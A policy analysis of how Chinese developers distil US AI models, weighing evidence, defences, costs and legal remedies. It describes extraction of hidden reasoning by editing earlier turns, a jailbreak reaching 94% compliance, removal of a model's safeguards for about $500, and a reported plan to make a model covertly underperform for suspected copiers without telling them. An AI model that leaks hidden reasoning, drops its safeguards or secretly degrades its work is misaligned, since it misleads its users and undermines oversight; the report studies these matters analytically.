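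Knowledgeable people can disagree about how important copying is because the benefit depends on what a developer already has. A developer with no good programming model may gain a great deal from a first batch of Claude's answers, while one that already has such a model gains much less, since its model succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. Lambert expects copying to be most useful when a developer enters a new field, citing a physics test on which American models are far ahead. He thinks the overall benefit has been shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

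The best model is also not always the best one to copy. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, and that the best teacher is frequently a smaller, unexpected model. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* compared three teachers, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, by collecting their verified answers to the same 1.89 million queries and training students on each set. Although all the answers were verified, the sets differed in how much the answers varied in length and how predictable their wording was. Two of the three teachers were Chinese, so Chinese developers have strong models to learn from at home.

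Chinese developers also distil from their own models. Training one model to be good at everything is difficult because it tends to lose old skills while learning new ones. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek and others therefore train a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and then distil the experts into one student model. The experts are usually versions of the same model and no bigger than the student. When a Chinese technical report mentions distillation, the word may refer to this method.

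### Hidden reasoning compared with ordinary answers

If copying is worthwhile because of reasoning traces, companies can protect themselves by hiding the traces. Two groups published evidence on this in autumn 2026 and reached different conclusions.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, dated 20 November 2026, argues that protecting exact reasoning traces is important for cybersecurity. Its evidence includes an experiment in which student models learned programming and defensive security work from either a teacher's exact traces or high-level summaries. The students trained on exact traces did better after fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement learning, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. O'Shei gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to show that hiding traces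 works.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers usually test a student model right after it has imitated the teacher, whereas a real copier would keep training it. They found that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on data that customers can easily get from current APIs improved at reasoning as much as students trained on the teacher's full hidden reasoning traces.

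Both results may be right. OpenAI's students had little reinforcement learning, and more might have closed the gap between them. A summary could also leave out more of what a student needs for a long security investigation than for a short mathematics problem. OpenAI compared exact traces with summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues warn about anything from which a copier can reconstruct approximate reasoning. Their result is probably more relevant to developers like Moonshot or DeepSeek, which can run reinforcement learning on a large scale. It suggests that losing access to hidden traces would slow these developers less than OpenAI's experiment implies.

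### How far behind Chinese models are

If copying has become a major source of Chinese progress, the gap between Chinese and American models should have narrowed. Just Security reports that Meserole testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped reduce this lead to 4 to 6 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured a smaller change. Its figures, also in Just Security, cover only cyber abilities. Open-weight models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

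Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

| Source | What it compares | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meserole | US and foreign models | 12–18 months | 4–6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Closed and open-weight models, cyber abilities | 6–10 months | 4–7 months |
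| Epoch AI | US and Chinese models, many tests | 7 months on average since 2023 | (same period) |

Comparing the midpoints of the ranges, Meserole's estimate of the lag fell by two thirds and the Institute's by less than a third. The Institute's two ranges overlap. Meserole leads a body whose members want help against distillation, so the Institute's figures deserve more weight, though they cover a narrower subject. Epoch AI wrote in April that the gap had changed little overall. It quoted Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu, as saying that the gap may be widening.

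A lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. If the length of task that the best model can finish doubles every eight months, a rival eight months behind can finish tasks half as long. If progress then speeds up and the length doubles every four months, a rival five and a half months behind can finish tasks only 39% as long, since $2^{-5.5/4} \approx 0.39$. Chinese developers may also appear closer than they are because, as Lambert says, they approach the standard tests differently from American developers.

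None of these measurements separates copying from other causes. In an example from CNAS, Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. One would expect this pattern whether Chinese developers copied the skills that are easiest to extract or spent their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

### Chips, talent and published research

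A shortage of computing power should hold Chinese developers back. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese companies can reduce that disadvantage by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. The more chips they get this way, the less of their progress can be attributed to copying.

China probably doesn't have an advantage in talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after allowing for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Still, DeepSeek's researchers have invented methods that reduce the cost of training and running models.

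Developers can use published research to catch up without copying a model's answers. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, some with several times less computing power for training. Earlier, a small academic team developed a program that predicts the shapes of proteins nearly as well as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. The team used no distillation and knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. American companies read Chinese papers too. Still, Epoch AI found training on stronger models' output the most convincing of the explanations it considered for how developers with few chips keep up.

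Insiders disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In the Reuters investigation that AsiaOne carried in November, a US official said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement. Both sides may also have had an interest in what they said, since the US government was preparing further restrictions and people close to Chinese developers have good reason to credit the engineers.

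The Chinese papers that Reuters collected describe modest projects. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 examples in two languages to train a large Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such teams. These projects show that American models were useful to Chinese researchers, including some at a major developer, but not that a leading Chinese model depends on American ones. The 2024 Shanghai team warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave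 developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

CNAS instead points to the copiers' behaviour, arguing that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market to invest in copying that was not worthwhile. This is persuasive evidence that copying helps, but not that it helps a lot, because copying is cheap. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, even 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, though the developer would also have to replace closed accounts. A developer would accept that for a modest improvement.

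CNAS also notes that China's industry for expert-written training data is weak, which suggests that developers get such data from American models. Kevin Xu replies in Interconnected that supplying data is a low-margin, easy-to-enter business, and that Chinese firms will meet the demand if it exists. On that view, the industry is small partly because copying is cheaper, and it would grow if copying stopped.

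### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most important test case because it came close to the best American models. At the time of scaling01's review, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 ranked third on a widely used index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a contest to build attractive web pages, it beat every other model, including Fable.

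Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Fable became public only two weeks before K3, but collecting enough answers in that time would have been easy. Anthropic later attributed a peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day to Alibaba, and at that rate a copier could gather in about seven hours as many examples as DeepSeek used to train the student models it distilled from R1. Making good use of the answers takes longer. Lambert calls the first round of imitation the start of "a long, strenuous process" of filtering data, retraining and reinforcement learning, and he concludes that Fable, as a teacher, likely had no impact on K3.

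OpenAI's evidence against Moonshot has a similar problem with dates. The July campaign that OpenAI disrupted grew large only in the last week of the month, more than a week after K3's launch, so the answers collected that week could not have contributed to the version of K3 that surprised Washington. Whoever collected them may have wanted them for a later model.

Moonshot could have learned more from older Claude models. The 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February took place early enough to help K3, and they involved programming, tool use and other skills that people now praise in K3. Learning from those exchanges would fit the broader charge that K3 benefited from American models, but not the specific claim about Fable. K3 beat Fable at web design, but that doesn't rule out copying, because a model can surpass the one it learned from. Lambert believes Anthropic's own Claude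 Sonnet once surpassed the larger Claude Opus after learning from it.

The White House offered a second explanation for K3's quality. Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reported an official's claim that Moonshot had trained the model on American chips it was not allowed to have. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the claim. Both accusations could be true, but each weakens the other as an explanation, because Moonshot would have needed Claude's answers less if it had more computing power.

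### The estimate of billions in lost profit

Bloomberg reported the US officials' estimate of billions in lost annual profit, citing an anonymous source. Officials have not said publicly which companies the estimate covers, which year it refers to or how they worked it out.

Any such estimate requires a guess about what customers would have done without the copied models. Suppose customers spend $1 billion a year on Chinese models that cost a fifth as much as American ones. If they would otherwise have bought the same amount of use from American companies, those companies lost $5 billion in sales, or $2 billion in profit at a 40% margin. But many customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap, and would have bought less or nothing at the higher price. If only a fifth of the demand had remained, the lost profit falls to $400 million. And if copying accounts for a quarter of the Chinese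 models' appeal, and their makers' own work for the rest, copying cost the American companies $100 million in profit.

The same sales figures can support a loss estimate of $2 billion or $100 million. The last step in the estimate depends on how much distillation improved the Chinese models, which nobody has measured, so the estimate isn't independent evidence that the improvement was large.

### Whether safeguards carry over

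Meserole claims that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is plainly true of filters that a company keeps separate from the model. But the original model learned in training to refuse some requests, and a copy could learn to refuse them too.

A student model can pick up its teacher's unsafe habits even when a copier tries to keep them out. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises an April 2026 experiment by Dang and colleagues in which the teacher had an unsafe habit of deleting things. Students trained on its output deleted things in 100% of trials, against 5% for the comparison models, and filtering the training data by keyword did not prevent this. In a second setting, where the unsafe habit was changing file permissions first, students did the same in 30 to 55% of trials, against 0 to 10% for the comparison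 models.

If bad habits can survive filtering, caution might too, but it seems unlikely to do so reliably. The security company Penligent reviewed several such experiments and concluded that transfer depends heavily on how closely the teacher and student models are related, how the developer trains the student and what kind of behaviour is involved. Claude and Kimi were built separately, and a developer copying Claude would pick up its refusals only by accident.

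A copier can also add its own safety training, so a finished model's behaviour depends greatly on its developer's choices. In an April 2026 study, Yong and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused fewer requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an even larger difference when it tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

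These tests are good evidence that some Chinese models are easier to misuse, but they don't show that copying is the cause. Moonshot or DeepSeek could have spent too little on safety training even if they had never used an answer from Claude or ChatGPT. A better test would compare two models from the same developer, only one of which had been trained on output from American models.

### How much of the risk comes from open weights

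Yong and colleagues also removed Kimi K2.5's safeguards with about $500 of further training, and the model kept nearly all its abilities. Even if Moonshot had copied Claude's refusals perfectly along with its programming skill, a criminal group could still have removed them for about $500. The refusals would mostly have restrained casual users and people using Kimi through Moonshot's own service.

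The midpoint of the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber abilities fell from 8 months to 5.5. If distillation caused the entire change, it gave criminals each new ability about two and a half months sooner. The true effect could be smaller, because better engineering and published research must have contributed something. It could also be larger, if chip restrictions would have widened the lag without distillation.

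Ten weeks could matter to a hospital that is repairing its software. But the hospital would face the same danger if an American company released an equally capable open-weight model.

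## Can the companies stop copying, and at what cost to other users?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published results suggesting that they had almost stopped one kind of copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of one type of attack fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. But both companies were mainly protecting hidden reasoning. They still sell ordinary answers to millions of strangers, and copiers can learn from those too.

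### Closing accounts and checking identity

Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation") (许, 2026). OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's investigators look for links between accounts and close linked accounts as a group.

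Copiers replace closed accounts, so faster closure makes each answer more expensive. Suppose a new account costs $20 and yields 860 answers a day, roughly the peak average in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A copier wants 800,000 answers, as many as DeepSeek used to train its small reasoning models. If accounts last 30 days, the copier needs 31 of them, which cost $620 on top of the price of the answers. If they last two hours, it needs about 11,000, which cost about $220,000. A small startup might give up at that price. A company the size of Alibaba could easily pay, though it would still have to find 11,000 accounts.

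Identity checks make each account harder to get, but a reseller can send a copier's requests through accounts in other people's names. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required prior approval for any service that connects third parties directly to its models. Businesses that only build a model into a feature of their own app are exempt. The rule gives OpenAI a reason to close an unapproved reseller's accounts without proving that any of the reseller's customers was copying its models, but it does not help OpenAI find resellers that never apply.

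### Regional bans

Because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese-controlled companies, it can close a Chinese developer's account without showing what the developer did with the answers. The ban also excludes people who have nothing to do with AI development, such as the staff of a Chinese-owned furniture maker in Germany.

Some users excluded by the ban will disguise their location, which makes copiers harder to identify. Suppose 5,000 people in China reach Claude through disguised connections and 100 of them work for copiers. Anthropic can then infer little about a user's purpose from a disguised connection, because 98% of the people using one are not copiers. Without the ban, most of the other 4,900 could sign up openly, and the remaining disguised accounts would look more suspicious. But the copiers could sign up openly too, and Anthropic would then have to identify them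 by their behaviour.

### Hiding reasoning traces

OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces. Anthropic tested how well this prevents copying by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, students trained on full traces scored 80.4% and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. In OpenAI's comparison on cybersecurity tests, students trained on full traces also did better when they could reason at length, scoring 36.0% against 26.2% on one test, but those trained on summaries did better at one much shorter reasoning limit.

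Anthropic's two scores show that students learned less from summaries than from full traces, but how much less depends on their scores before training. If they started at 60%, the summaries raised their scores by 11.8 points, 58% of the 20.4 points they could have gained from full traces. If they started at 70%, the summaries gave them only 17% of the possible gain. In the first case, a copier limited to summaries would still find them well worth collecting.

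Both companies have also made it harder to recover the hidden text. On its newest models, Anthropic prevents API accounts created after 31 August 2026 from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Copiers had made such edits so they could attempt extraction repeatedly. Older Claude models cannot read newer ones' reasoning. OpenAI ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone changes an earlier message. It introduced this protection in GPT-6.2 after the July campaign, whose operators, OpenAI said, manipulated the models without breaking the encryption.

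### Classifiers and OpenAI's November results

OpenAI uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to check each request for an attempt to obtain hidden reasoning and each answer for reasoning that has leaked into it. It also trains its main models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. The classifier that checks answers covers both the text a customer reads and the values a model sends to other programs.

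OpenAI reported on 20 November how well these defences worked together. The attackers in the test were AI models with access only to what an outside customer would see, and they adjusted their approach to the target's replies. The figures are averages across six attacking models.

| Reasoning the attackers tried to extract | Success against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra |
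|---|---|---|
| From earlier questions | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are large improvements, but both the model and its defences changed between the two columns, so the test cannot show how much any single defence contributed. It also doesn't cover ordinary answers, which OpenAI gives to every customer. The results depend on how good the six attacking models were at finding weaknesses, and a team of people with months to spare might find one that all six missed.

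A low success rate is most useful when the company also closes accounts quickly. If a copier makes 20 attempts before losing an account, and each attempt has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the chance of obtaining at least one trace is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{20} \approx 3.9\%$$

At the old rate of 54.0%, success would be almost certain. A copier would need about 400 million attempts to collect 800,000 traces at the new rate. These calculations assume every attempt is equally likely to succeed. If a copier found one method that worked every time, it could collect traces quickly until OpenAI noticed, even if the average success rate across all methods stayed close to zero.

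Anthropic's figure, unlike OpenAI's, comes from real customers' traffic. The company said that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). But Anthropic can count only the copying it detects. Suppose copiers used to take 100 billion tokens and Anthropic detected all of them. If they now take 10 billion and it detects only 1 billion, Anthropic would report a 99% reduction when the true figure is 90%. OpenAI's test avoids this problem because the testers know about every attempt.

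### Answers that teach a student less

Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". A model can often express a good answer in several ways, and a company could choose the wording that is least useful for training another model. It could also leave out steps, or put small errors in the working while keeping the final answer correct. A customer who wants only the answer might never notice, but a mathematics teacher who wants to show the working to a class would.

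Experiments with small models have shown that such changes can make students less accurate. But after imitating the altered answers, a copier can use reinforcement learning, which may make up for much of the damage, as Javaheri and colleagues found it did for hidden reasoning. In the earlier example, imitating good answers raised a student's chance of solving a hard problem at least once in 16 tries from 1.6% to 81%. If altered answers raised its success rate per try to only 2%, that chance would still be $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or 28%, which leaves enough successes for reinforcement learning to learn from.

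A company can limit the harm to honest customers by changing its service only for people it suspects. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted a June announcement in which Anthropic described a similar approach. The company would make Claude Fable 5 less effective for people using it to develop competing models, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It distinguished these safeguards from its measures against distillation, which users can see. Willison believed Anthropic had not announced hidden safeguards of this kind before.

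### Watermarks that survive training

A copier can weaken the evidence from a watermark by mixing the watermarked answers with other text in the student model's training data. If mixing halves the student's bias towards the watermarked words, the company needs to test four times as many words of the student's output to be equally certain. The company can easily get that much text from an open-weight model. But if the copier thoroughly rewrote the answers before training, the bias may be gone, in which case testing more text would not help.

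A stronger watermark survives more mixing, but it also has more effect on the model's choice of words for every customer, so it is more likely to make the text worse. The company can detect the watermark only after the student model has been trained and perhaps released. A clear result can then support a complaint or a lawsuit, but the company can't remove the abilities the student model has already copied.

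### Limiting first access to trusted customers

A restricted release delays copiers only while it lasts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, then to ChatGPT subscribers and API customers over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI did not give distillation as the reason. A few days would hardly matter to a copier that spends months preparing data and training. A delay of several months would matter more, but it would let larger companies with early access get ahead of smaller ones that had to wait.

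### Answers that other people collect

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that distillation could be solved with technology, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Technology can protect answers only until a customer receives them. If a developer downloads conversations that people have posted on the web or researchers have published in collections, the AI company has no request for a classifier to block and no account from that developer to close.

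Resellers could supply much more. A reseller with 10,000 customers who each send 50 requests a day could save 800,000 conversations in less than two days and sell the same set to several developers. The requests would look ordinary because they would come from real programmers and students. Anthropic's February post describes networks that resell access to Claude but gives no evidence that they also sell conversations.

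A collection of real conversations would contain many easy questions and few of the hard problems a developer most needs. It would normally include, at best, summaries of the model's hidden reasoning, not the reasoning itself. Still, it would show what people actually ask for, which is difficult to invent.

OpenAI tried to cover this trade in the usage policies that took effect on 20 November. They forbid using its models or their output to create or select training data for a substitute for OpenAI's models, even if the person doing so acts for someone else or never trains a model. The reseller in the example would break this rule by selling conversations for that purpose, but a developer that downloads published conversations may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. New defences also don't stop copiers from using answers they already hold, such as those from the 151 million exchanges that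 Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, although these answers will lose value as better models appear.

### Which defences gain from shared information

A warning from a competitor is most useful for defences that depend on knowing who a customer is.

| Defence | What another company's information adds |
|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Payment details, addresses and other links to accounts that the company has missed |
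| Checking identity | The false names and documents that a copier has already used elsewhere |
| Classifiers | Examples of new attacks, though another model may respond to them differently |
| Hiding reasoning | Usually little, except when several companies' models have the same weakness |
| Altering answers | Little, because each company controls its own model's answers |
| Watermarks | Little, because each company can test for its own watermark |
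| Limiting first access | No warning helps much if a competitor sells an equally good model at once |

OpenAI already shares clues about attackers' methods with other AI providers, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI also recommends that developers keep records of successful attacks and repeat those attacks whenever they update their defences. If companies exchanged these records, each could test its defences against attacks that only another company had seen. The records would have to stay confidential because they would also help copiers.

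Good defences at one company can send copiers to less protected models elsewhere, which Anthropic gave as a reason for publishing its methods. It also pointed out that copiers are paying customers, so a company that does nothing saves the cost of defences and keeps the income. According to 许, Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and given up meaningful revenue. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 3 trillion tokens would bring in $30 million. A competitor with weak defences could collect that money instead, and the copiers would copy its models.

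### The costs to other users

Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for customers to check what an AI agent is doing. If a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database, a summary might show only that the agent is removing duplicate records, while the full trace would show that it has assumed two people with the same name are the same person. O'Shei, who writes about building AI systems, argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to work out what went wrong. He concedes that written reasoning is not always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign of a problem.

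OpenAI makes much the same point in its own safety research, saying that reasoning traces can help monitoring systems judge whether an agent is behaving safely. OpenAI can read its models' full traces, but its customers have to rely on summaries and the actions they can see. The company replies that large numbers of exact traces could give a student model skills beyond the work they record, even if all of that work was harmless. That is a stronger reason to withhold traces in bulk than to withhold a single trace from a customer investigating an accident.

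Developers who aren't copying the models also have to change their software. Programs often shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or cutting the results of earlier steps. With OpenAI's new protection, either change makes the model lose the reasoning that came after the edited part, and redoing it takes time, costs money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to conversations without altering what is already there, and offers a tool for shortening them safely. Anthropic acknowledges that it has also required some developers to update their software.

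Classifiers sometimes block honest requests. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1%, close to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. At that rate, a person who asks a few questions a day would rarely be blocked, but an agent may send hundreds of requests during one task. If 0.1% of honest requests triggered the classifier at random, an agent that sent 200 would have an 18% chance of at least one interruption. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with false-alarm rates below 0.1%. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts cost copiers money, but honest customers also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake. OpenAI's November report gave no false-alarm rate, according to 日本時事新聞, so readers cannot tell how many honest requests OpenAI blocked to reach its 0.2%.

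Wrongly closing an account does more harm than wrongly blocking a request, because a business may lose a service its own customers depend on. Companies that close accounts within two hours leave little time for a person to check the evidence. If OpenAI closed 10,000 accounts a week and was wrong about 1% of them, it would cut off 100 innocent customers. It could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more evidence, but copiers would collect more answers in the meantime.

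OpenAI's new policy also creates a problem for researchers because it covers common methods of building models, including using OpenAI's models to grade answers or select training data. The ban applies when the purpose is to make a substitute for OpenAI's models, which leaves room for much academic work. But a university group that releases a general-purpose model may not know whether OpenAI would consider it a substitute. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that prominent early research on reasoning models relied on Gemini. A company's false-alarm rate would not count groups that avoid such work for fear of losing their accounts.

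Silent limits are especially awkward for research. A group comparing ways to train models might conclude that Fable is bad at the task, when Anthropic had deliberately made it less effective. If Fable visibly refused, the group would at least know to use another model or ask for permission.

The defences could also raise prices, since someone has to pay for classifiers, investigators and lost sales. There is no sign of higher list prices at OpenAI so far, and it cut the price of its top model by 20% when it released GPT-6.2. A customer whose software edits conversations may still pay more, because the model has to repeat some of its reasoning. A 25% rise in that customer's usage would cancel out the price cut.

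## Is the copying illegal, and what has the US government done?

US law does not forbid distillation itself. The security agencies that accused six Chinese companies in September recognised it as a legitimate and useful technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. A court case over copying therefore has to rest on something else, such as a broken contract or a false name on an account.

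### Claims a company could bring

Under US law, the strength of each claim depends mostly on how the copier got the answers. The claims compare roughly as follows for three copiers who all train a competing model.

| Claim | Customer using their own name | Developer using false accounts | Developer that also extracts hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Strong | Strong, unless only a reseller accepted the terms | Strong, unless only a reseller accepted the terms |
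| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secrets | Weak | Weak | Plausible |
| Unauthorised computer access | Weak | Plausible, especially after a ban | Plausible, especially after a ban |
| Fraud | Weak | Plausible | Plausible |

**Breach of contract** is the simplest claim. The customer accepted terms that forbid building a competing model with the answers, and then built one. The company would have to prove that the customer trained on the answers, which its own records cannot show. It would also have to prove its loss, which would mainly be sales lost to the copied model and hard to estimate.

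A contract also binds only those who accepted it. If a developer in Beijing buys Claude's answers from a reseller, the reseller has accepted Anthropic's terms, but the developer may not have. Anthropic could sue the reseller. It could also argue that the developer persuaded the reseller to break its contract, but it would then have to show that the developer knew about the terms.

Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that would give a company something like its own private copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed, partly for this reason, a lawsuit by X Corp. against Bright Data, which had collected and sold posts from X. An AI company that sued over copied answers could face the same objection. It could reply that its terms forbid using the answers to build a competitor, not copying text in general.

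**Copyright** is hard to use against distillation because it protects only works with a human author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this when it refused copyright for a picture that computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his AI system had made by itself. If a customer contributes enough to an answer for copyright to apply, the customer is normally the author. OpenAI's 2023 business terms also gave customers whatever rights OpenAI had in the output. Anthropic and OpenAI own the copyright in the software their staff wrote, but distillation does not copy it.

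Even if the companies owned the answers, they might not want a court to rule that training on them infringes copyright. American AI companies are themselves defending lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over the material they trained on, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They usually argue that training is fair use, an exception to copyright. In June 2025 a federal judge accepted this argument for Anthropic's training on books, though not for its library of pirated copies. A Chinese developer could cite that ruling against Anthropic. Anthropic's best answer would be that a copied model competes directly with Claude, whereas Claude does not replace a novel.

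**Trade secret law** protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An answer sold to any customer is hardly secret. A model's hidden reasoning is easier to call secret, because the companies encrypt it, show customers only summaries and close the accounts of people who try to extract it. Federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, but it expressly allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. A developer that lied to open accounts and then extracted hidden reasoning would have trouble calling this reverse engineering, though one that studied ordinary answers under its own name could do so more easily.

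In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. That case was more straightforward than one over copying would be, because prosecutors accused him of taking Google's confidential files, whereas someone copying a model collects answers that Google chose to sell.

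**Computer access law** applies to people who enter a computer, or parts of it, without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. The same reasoning would protect a customer who has permission to use ChatGPT and later misuses the answers.

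Someone who returns to a service after being banned has a weaker legal position. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its network addresses. Anthropic could argue that a Chinese developer does the same when it opens new accounts after Anthropic closes its old ones. That argument is weaker if the developer's only notice was a general ban on Chinese-controlled companies. It is also uncertain whether hidden reasoning counts as a closed part of the computer when the model itself outputs the text.

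**Fraud** fits the use of false identities better. A copier could be guilty of fraud even if it paid full price. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor had lied about a supplier to win a contract but had done the work. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to show that he meant to cause an economic loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that a copier set out to obtain money or property. Computing time and confidential reasoning are more likely to count as property than ordinary answers. A company suing for fraud itself would normally have to prove that it suffered harm.

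### Enforcing a judgment in China

A US court can order a Chinese developer to pay, but the developer may keep its staff, computers and money in China. The two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, so the American company would have to ask a Chinese court to recognise the ruling. Evidence is also a problem. The best proof that a developer trained on Claude's answers would be its own training records, and China's Data Security Law bars companies from handing data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval.

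Motorola Solutions' lawsuit against Hytera, a Chinese rival in the radio business, shows that such cases can succeed. In 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola about $765 million because Hytera had taken trade secrets and copied software. Hytera had hired Motorola engineers who brought thousands of confidential documents with them, which is much clearer evidence than a pattern of API requests. It also sold radios in the United States, so an American court had some power over its business. But an appeals court was still reviewing the damages in 2024, and AI developers would release several generations of models in the time such a case takes.

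The same judgment would matter more to Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, than to a startup with no American assets. A court could also order a developer to stop distributing a copied model, but thousands of people might already have downloaded it. These difficulties help explain why supporters of tougher measures look to the government, which can restrict a Chinese company's access to chips and customers without first winning a lawsuit.

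### The Action Plan and the April memorandum

President Trump released the AI Action Plan in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists its three aims as faster innovation, more American AI infrastructure and leadership in international diplomacy. Besides proposing the information sharing centre, the plan directed federal agencies to share known weaknesses in AI systems with the private sector, using existing channels where possible. It also directed defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to help leading developers protect their work from hackers, insiders and other threats. This last instruction could cover distillation, but officials wrote it for security threats in general.

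The government turned to distillation specifically in April 2026, within about two weeks of Bloomberg's report. Members of Congress introduced a bill on 15 April, the House of Representatives' China committee heard testimony the next day, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memorandum the first major US response to the companies' complaints.

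Michael Kratsios, who directs the office, signed the memorandum and addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies. It accuses foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its four commitments. The administration would:

- share information with American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved";
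- enable companies to coordinate better with each other against these attempts;
- work with industry on best practices for finding and stopping them;
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

The second commitment is the most relevant to the Forum. In it, the White House says publicly that it wants competitors to coordinate, but a memorandum from a science adviser cannot change antitrust law, so a company's lawyers could not rely on it as a defence. The fourth commits the administration only to considering penalties. NSTM-4, which The Next Web described as a policy memorandum, announced no sanctions. Kratsios suggested another reason not to copy, writing that as detection improves, developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models.

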